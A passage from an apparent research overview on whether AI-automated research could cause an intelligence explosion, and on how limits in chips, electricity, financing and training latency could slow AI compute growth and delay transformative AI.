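### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With a threshold of 15 percent per ECI point, his estimate implies that research productivity rises by only 1.5 to 3 percent per point and has risen by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 since February 2025.

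Those figures are pessimistic, but not unreasonable. Kwa estimated a labour uplift of 2.5 at Anthropic. If labour counts for half of research effort, that uplift raises effort by a factor of about 1.6, the top of Naam's range. Much of the gap between Naam and Cunningham and colleagues could therefore come from how much one trusts Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the rest of Naam's case. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup, and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. That last point now looks wrong, given what Epoch AI and METR have found. The other points remain relevant, but they would hold for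 any loop below the threshold, so they can't show how far below it this one is.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research is easier to automate than sceptics think. He points out that a computer can check many measures of success in AI research, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Discoveries are also useful beyond the task that prompted them. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation.

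Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That would transform timelines, but the argument is mainly that AI will soon be able to do the research. It doesn't show that the AI workforce would keep growing faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r*. The higher *r* is, the more slowly ideas get harder to find. Most of the estimates came from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

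| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a common type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90 percent range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI chips, 2006 to 2022 | about 5 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, and preliminary work by Epoch AI suggested that language models have an *r* at least as high. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough. It comes from dividing a median improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

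These estimates leave out some kinds of progress, such as better use of a model after training and abilities that earlier models lacked. Allowing for them, Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI software between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers also had growing computing power for experiments when the historical gains were made. The final range includes values above and below the threshold, so the historical record can't show whether automated research would accelerate or slow down. Cunningham and colleagues get a return of about 1 partly because they count the growth in chips as research effort from the start.

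The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find and that this makes an explosion less likely. Rising difficulty does make one less likely, but it doesn't prevent one by itself, since ideas also get harder to find in the version of the toy model where progress accelerates.

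Fixed compute may also limit algorithmic progress. If new algorithms help mostly in bigger training runs, as many past ones did, a laboratory that stops scaling up will run out of improvements it can use. Cunningham and colleagues reply that a company with a fixed supply of chips might look for other kinds of algorithm.

AI may also improve only some parts of the process, in which case the speedup would be temporary. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that part's compute to zero, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

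### Loops across sectors and laboratories

AI can improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models several sectors that feed into one another. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the test then uses a matrix of how strongly progress in each sector speeds up every other, rather than a single elasticity. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole set of sectors reinforces itself, is above 1.

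Estimates that consider only software can understate the chance of sustained acceleration, because software and chips can speed up each other's progress. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software makes software improve 0.6 percent faster and chips 0.5 percent faster, while a 1 percent improvement in chips makes chips improve 0.6 percent faster and software 0.5 percent faster. Neither sector could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.6 percent is below the 1 percent threshold. But if both improve by 1 percent, each then improves 1.1 percent faster, which is above it. However, chip factories take years to build, which slows this feedback loop. AI companies' revenue forms another loop, since it pays for more computing power.

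Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by treating AI progress like an epidemic. An epidemic spreads if each case causes more than one new case on average. The equivalent number for AI is:

*R = χ × a / σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, and *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model. The term *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Slow code review lowers *χ*, so a company could have very capable AI researchers and still have an *R* below 1.

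In this model, extra money or researchers speed up progress without necessarily changing *R*, so a laboratory can move fast with an *R* below 1, or cross that threshold long before anyone notices a change. Burtsev also shows that if laboratories learn enough from one another, they can be above the threshold as a group even when each is below it alone.

Burtsev ran the model with feedback of different strengths, placing artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit of the current research approach and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, a date based on older expert surveys. The numbers are illustrations and not forecasts:

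| Feedback | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| *R* always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| *R* slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Stronger | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Strongest | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Feedback from AI-accelerated research has more time to compound before the later milestone, so it shortens the wait for that milestone by a much larger factor than the wait for AGI. Two forecasters who roughly agree on when AGI will arrive could therefore disagree by decades on when the later milestone will follow.

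### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

The Jones model accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, but it doesn't limit how much a big enough workforce could do at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there must be such a limit. No number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find each improvement, install it and test it before the next round can start.

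For AI research, Trammell identifies two constraints. Experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments side by side but don't make any one of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Better tools for coordination can raise the limit, but improving those tools is itself a research problem. What happens after automation depends on how quickly the limit rises:

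- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the ordinary condition for self-sustaining acceleration still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being improved, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

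This makes estimates of *r* less decisive, because a high *r* no longer guarantees runaway software progress on fixed inputs, although a low *r* still rules it out.

Trammell gives several reasons why the constraint may be mild. AI researchers can share code, experiment logs and their full working memory, so switching from people to AI should allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. They could also become smarter rather than more numerous. But copies of one model currently tend to think alike, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand different people.

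Nobody has measured how many agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster. In a related METR test with a single agent, Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent's gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that more computing power can simply replace researchers, but it comes from one run on a problem that people had already worked on heavily.

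### Physical limits

There is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think this limit is just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all of AI research. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. Human abilities also vary widely, and nothing suggests that the best people are close to a maximum.

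Those are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't show how quickly returns would fall. Progress stops accelerating when *r* drops below 1, which could happen long before it reaches zero. In Burtsev's model, *R* always falls below 1 close to the limit of a given research approach. A new approach can raise the limit and start another burst, so progress could alternate between bursts and slower periods.

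### The time it takes to train a new model

Training time limits even a strong feedback loop. Training a frontier model can take months, so doublings can't happen within days if each one needs a new training run. Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements don't need one, such as better tools around an existing model. Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

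*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the delay changes what kind of growth is possible. Standard models treat feedback as continuous, so capability reaches infinity on a finite date if its growth rate is proportional to its current level raised to a power above one. Real feedback comes in steps. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps fit before any date, and capability stays finite however much each step adds. Capability could reach infinity only if the time per step shrank towards zero quickly enough, which the paper describes as highly unlikely.

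Burtsev's model has a similar speed limit. With *R* at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 a year, however much a company spends on research. To grow its lead faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise *R*.

Growth in steps can still be extremely fast. Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current capability level. Starting from 2, the level rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806 within eighteen months. But a milestone three generations away still cannot arrive in less than eighteen months.

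## Can the supply of chips, electricity and money keep growing?

The leading AI companies can probably keep multiplying their computing power by about four every year until around 2028. The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year, so these companies need a larger share of it each year. Once they can't increase their share, their computing power will grow only as fast as the supply. Keeping up the old pace would then take more investment than the world could afford without an economic boom.

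### What Epoch AI projected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The table shows the largest run that each limit would allow in 2030. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

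| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
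| Latency (unavoidable delays within a run) | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, a step about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected electricity to limit developers first, followed by chips.

The estimate of the power needed for such a run starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model that drew 27 megawatts (0.027 GW) during training. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be about four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic would double efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

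The projections have held up well so far. The largest training run on Epoch AI's public list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4. Fourfold annual growth over the 28 months between the two releases would also produce a 25-fold increase. Companies may have trained larger models since then without disclosing the compute.

The supply of chips has grown slightly faster than expected. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the world's installed AI computing capacity would grow by a factor of 2.3 a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to late 2026.

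### Chips

An AI chip combines logic, the part that calculates, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. All three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

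Logic has been easier to get because AI companies can outbid phone and computer makers for the production lines they share. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. That leaves plenty of room to grow, but if AI companies doubled their use of logic every year while supply grew 15 percent a year, they would need all of it in just under four years.

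After that, making more logic chips would require new factories. TSMC's capacity to make wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, grew only about 8 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that growth could rise to 27 percent a year if TSMC increased its investment by 50 percent a year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* puts TSMC's planned investment for 2026 at up to $56 billion.

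By late 2026, several components were scarce at once. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported third-quarter shortages of packaging and of TSMC's two most advanced kinds of logic chip. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* also reported shortages of optical parts and circuit boards. Broadcom helps Google produce its AI chips (TPUs).

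Supply can grow very fast even during a shortage. Packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month, although TSMC had planned to increase it by only 60 percent a year. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports industry rumours that capacity will nearly triple from that level, though the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Broadcom's TPU shipments, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

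Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter across the industry has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year. It may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If chip production kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would be more than enough for the training run that Epoch AI projected in 2024, which would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get at most a fifth of production, chipmakers would have to produce about 100 million. They sold roughly 13 million in 2025, so at the current rate they would pass 100 million a year in 2028.

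The largest single data centres have grown faster than the total supply. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.1 million at Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of xAI's owner, SpaceX. But none of the sites that Epoch AI tracks would break that record until October 2027. The record would then reach 3.7 million by January 2028, compared with about 5 million on the seven-month trend. Epoch AI's data cover only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so there could be a larger site that it doesn't track.

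Most of these figures come from Epoch AI, which infers them from company accounts, satellite images and building permits. An error in its methods could therefore affect several of them at once.

### Electricity

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, forecast in *Scaling Intelligence* that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 GW. Their reasoning starts from a simple relation:

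*growth of power = growth of training compute / (growth of energy efficiency × growth of run length)*

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, while energy efficiency improves by 40 percent and training runs get 15 percent longer, the power needed grows 2.8-fold a year. Longer runs used to limit this growth more by spreading the work over more time, but many runs already exceed 100 days, and developers don't want to finish a model with outdated methods. All AI data centres together could need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, about half of it in the United States. This is a forecast of developers' demand and doesn't show that utilities could supply that much power.

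Individual sites are growing fast enough to reach the lower end of that range early. The largest site had a capacity of about 1.1 GW in spring 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest site doubles every ten months. At that pace, the largest site would reach 4 GW around the end of 2027.

Companies can build a working AI data centre on empty land in under two years, but the electricity grid expands much more slowly. In 2024, a new US power plant typically waited about five years for a grid connection, new transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two.

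Generating electricity on site avoids some of these delays, and it is affordable. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building all the gas plants AI companies needed, with carbon capture, would add only about 20 percent to what they spend on chips. The figure would rise to about 40 percent by 2030, because computing power gets cheaper faster than it gets more energy-efficient.

But on-site power has limits. Existing plants have mostly sold their output under long contracts. When Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300, arguing that Amazon was avoiding its share of grid costs. Gas plants can be built in under two years, but they may need new pipelines.

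Local opposition is another obstacle. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Opponents often object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

A developer that loses a local vote can build elsewhere, so these votes are more likely to delay projects and raise costs than to stop growth. They could still matter a good deal, because about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Sites that already have permits and a large grid connection are also scarce, and losing one could delay a developer by years.

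### Splitting a run across sites

A developer that can't get enough power at one site can train a model across several. Google DeepMind has already done this. Training works through the data in batches, and the sites need to exchange results only once per batch.

The distance between data centres does little to limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI considered US data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. For each exchange of data, signals would take about 0.11 seconds to go round the loop twice. A 300-day run could therefore fit in about 240 million exchanges, enough for roughly 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

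The volume of data is a bigger problem. With one of the best network switches of 2024 at each site, each exchange would take about five seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can install more switches and fibre, and Epoch AI expected this to raise the limit to at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The extra equipment would be cheap compared with the chips.

### The latency limit

Even with unlimited chips and electricity, a training run can't be arbitrarily large, because some calculations have to wait for others. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. The next batch can't start until the model has learned from the last one. The shortest possible run is therefore:

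*minimum time = number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer*

Bigger batches would mean fewer of them, but above a certain size they teach the model little more per batch.

Epoch AI estimated the delay for each layer at about 120 millionths of a second if the chips are in the same server. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model that a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the run would need about 230 million batches. Each batch could then take a tenth of a second, which is enough time for roughly 850 layers. The run would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

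Real runs this large would have to pass data between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is still about 35 times the run projected for 2030. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach the limit in about 2032. Better networks would postpone this. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, halving the delay nearly triples the largest possible run.

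### Money

Revenue has risen even faster than spending on computing. Between the end of 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold, from roughly $9 billion to over $47 billion. Its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

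The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase their spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 percent a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together would be investing more than their operations bring in. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings.

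Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of which investors arranged before its revenue grew sharply. For $34.5 billion of it, a separate company borrows the money, buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments cover the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

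That promise matters to investors, who accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Some of the difference reflects the order of repayment, since lenders without Broadcom's support are repaid last. Broadcom and two investment firms want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW of computing by 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, so the plan could cost around $1 trillion.

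Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the evidence supports this for the largest companies. But The Information reports from a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies that capital has become the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since smaller companies don't have Google or Broadcom to guarantee their debts.

Investors have to keep believing that AI revenue will grow several-fold a year and that today's chips will still be profitable when the last payments fall due. The guarantees from Broadcom and Google are also weaker than they look, because both companies earn money from the same boom. A fall in demand for AI would hurt them just when lenders called on them to pay. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might slow before 2030.

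### Customers and researchers compete for the same chips

Chips that are serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) described paying Anthropic customers running into usage limits and outages. Companies have to order computing power before they know how much demand there will be, and they lose money if they order too much or customers if they order too little.

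Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) argues that supply is falling behind demand. The number of tokens AI models process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them at a given model size grows about 3.4-fold. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, while demand was 0.2 to 4 billion. At these growth rates, demand would close even a fivefold gap in about 18 months. For long coding sessions, the same chips could produce only 0.5 billion tokens a second, so a shortage may already have begun. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May 2026.

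These estimates are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and much of the growth may come from small, cheap ones. Chips are also getting better at generating tokens. Epoch AI found in November that capacity for serving AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6 times.

In 2025, AI companies used roughly equal amounts of power for training, for experiments and for serving customers. Suppose a company starts with that split, its total computing power grows fourfold in a year and its customers want ten times as many tokens. Serving them would take up all the growth, leaving training and experiments with as much computing power as before. If chips became 1.8 times as good at serving for the same computing power, which is roughly what the November figures imply, the computing power left for training and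 experiments would still triple.

A company can also raise prices, limit usage or move customers to smaller models. But customers bring in the revenue that pays for more chips, so it can't neglect them for long. Within research, it would then have to choose between experiments and final training runs. According to Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, the final run comes at the end of a long process that includes generating data and training models that companies never release. A company could therefore protect its largest runs by cutting experiments, but its algorithms would then improve more slowly.

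### When the leading companies run out of room

The different parts of the industry are growing at very different rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | about 4 times | 6 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| New AI computing power worldwide | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Electrical capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | 10 months |
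| Investment by the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Investment can grow more slowly than computing power because chips get cheaper for the performance they offer. But no company can outgrow the world's supply of chips forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose their share was a quarter, their computing power grows fourfold a year and the total grows 2.5 times:

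| End of year | World total (2025 = 100) | The three companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 2026 | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| 2027 | 625 | 400 | 64% |
| 2028 | 1,563 | 1,600 | 102% |

Their share grows by a factor of 4/2.5, or 1.6, each year, so the time until they use everything is:

*years = ln(1 / 0.25) / ln(1.6) ≈ 2.9*

The three companies would have to slow down before then, because Google, Meta and many smaller companies need chips too. If the three could never get more than 60 percent of the total supply, they would reach that limit in less than two years. But if the supply triples each year, as it did in 2025, they could keep going for almost five years before using all of it.

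The three companies can also rent from one another, but this doesn't increase their combined share of computing power. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

Once the companies can no longer expand this quickly, their growth would fall from four times a year to about 2.5 times (from 0.6 powers of ten a year to 0.4). The largest training runs could keep growing faster for a while, because companies could give them a larger share of their chips. In 2025 a single run used only about 2.5 percent of the world's installed computing power.

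In the optimistic case, supply grows faster to meet demand. AI revenue has grown much faster than most people expected, packaging capacity has exceeded TSMC's plans, and lenders are still willing to fund more. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, that growth could pay for far more chips.

But Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies' growth depends on the total supply, sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling investment every year, even as chips improve. If investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would still reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of the world's current economic output. A slowdown around 2028 is therefore more likely than not, unless AI has begun to transform the economy by then. Progress would continue even if investment stayed flat, because companies would still add chips every year, and each new generation would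 be better than the last.

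## How long would a slowdown in computing growth delay transformative AI?

If transformative AI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best models, a severe slowdown in computing growth would delay it by roughly two to seven years. The delay would be near two years if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and near seven if their progress slows in step with compute. If AI speeds up software research enough, transformative AI could arrive sooner despite the slowdown.

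The numbers below are illustrative. All growth rates are in powers of ten per year.

| Case | Growth of compute | Growth of efficiency | Growth of effective compute | Years to cover four powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Compute slows, software doesn't | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Software slows in the same proportion | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 10.9 |
| Compute slows, but AI triples software growth | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

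The second case assumes that researchers can keep finding improvements without a fast-growing supply of chips. The third assumes that software progress depends entirely on growing compute. The last assumes that AI labour more than makes up for the missing chips. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, tripling software progress with the same chips requires nine times as much labour, and more as ideas get harder to find.

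Growth of 0.2 powers of ten means about 60 percent more compute each year. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* explains how growth could fall that far. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and even at full capacity it might support only 20 percent annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also improved by 30 percent a year, computing power would grow by a little over 50 percent a year.

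Other forecasters expect a gentler decline. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and that growth then slows gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. On that path, growth wouldn't fall to 0.2 powers of ten a year (about 1.6-fold) until the mid-2040s. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. If OpenAI kept growing at its past rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push that back to about 2035.

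The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. If compute grows at the old rate for two more years, effective compute will have risen by 2.2 powers of ten. Even if software then slows in proportion, the total wait is 6.9 years rather than 10.9. A milestone only two powers of ten away would arrive before the slowdown, so it would not be delayed.

### Does software progress depend on growing compute?

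The second and third cases differ only in what happens to software, but they are more than five years apart. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, present the main evidence that software would slow too. They tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold.

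Researchers first replaced the newer components of a small modern language model, such as its optimiser and its method of tracking word order, to see how much extra compute it needed without them. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

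They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The important comparison was between the Transformer and the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. For each design, they fitted a curve to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

*loss − 1.9 = constant × C^(−α)*

*C* is training compute, and 1.9 is roughly the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra compute helps the Transformer more. The Transformer's advantage, measured by comparing the compute each design needs to reach the same loss, grows in proportion to *C* to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

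Extending the curves to the size of 2023's training runs gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to the Transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs, multiplied that gain by 3.7, and the other changes counted multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on the size of the run made up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

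Much of the apparent progress from new ideas could therefore come from one old idea, the Transformer, whose advantage over LSTMs increases as training runs grow. A series of increasingly large modern Transformers gains about 63 percent in efficiency every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over a plain Transformer stays constant at twofold. The gains relative to LSTMs would stop if training runs stopped growing.

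The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and the result is sensitive to the fitted exponents. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction changes the total gain from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that scale matters but objects to extending the curves across five powers of ten. It suggests that better training data explains much of the rest. It also points out that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale alone can't explain.

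The time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is also hard to reconcile with the strictest view. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and the training runs that matched it got smaller, yet efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year. Some of that gain may reflect better data or faster code, and researchers had more chips for experiments each year, so the gain doesn't show what would happen if all compute stopped growing.

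Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate the size of the effect. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025, while compute was growing. For runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, or 0.28 powers of ten a year instead of 0.52, so about half of the progress depended on larger runs. If the same were true in the worked example, software growth would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, and the wait would be 7.5 years.

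Even that may be optimistic, because the switch to the Transformer also accounts for most of the gain at fixed compute. Without another invention of that size, progress would be much slower. Forethought adds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, probably gain more from scale than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They used a constant factor of 2, but other studies found that the factor grows with compute, with values of 7 and 20 in large runs.

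Cunningham and colleagues describe the extreme case with a simple formula:

*capability = min(A, T) × T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until *A* equals *T*. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs only because they expected large runs. University laboratories already look for methods that get more out of small ones.

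The history of scaling can also support the case for faster progress. Forethought argues that each new level of compute may open up useful algorithms that nobody could have found, or would have wanted, at a smaller scale. If so, a company whose compute stopped growing in the 2030s might have far more left to discover than one whose compute stopped growing in 2020.

The most likely result lies between the second and third cases. Software progress would slow if compute growth did, but probably less than proportionally, because people and AI systems would shift to work that the available chips allowed.

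### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* works out the third case in detail. METR published it in November 2025, when time horizons still seemed to be doubling every seven months. The model has three parts:

- A model's time horizon depends on effective compute.
- Algorithmic efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute.
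- Training compute and experiment compute grow together.

From 2019 to 2025, both compute and time horizons grew at steady exponential rates. Together with the three assumptions, this gives:

*future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of compute / past growth of compute)*

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons.

The relationship holds only if a given percentage increase in compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage however much compute was used before. The paper tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the results fell close to a straight line, and a tenfold increase in compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line showed signs of flattening among the largest models.

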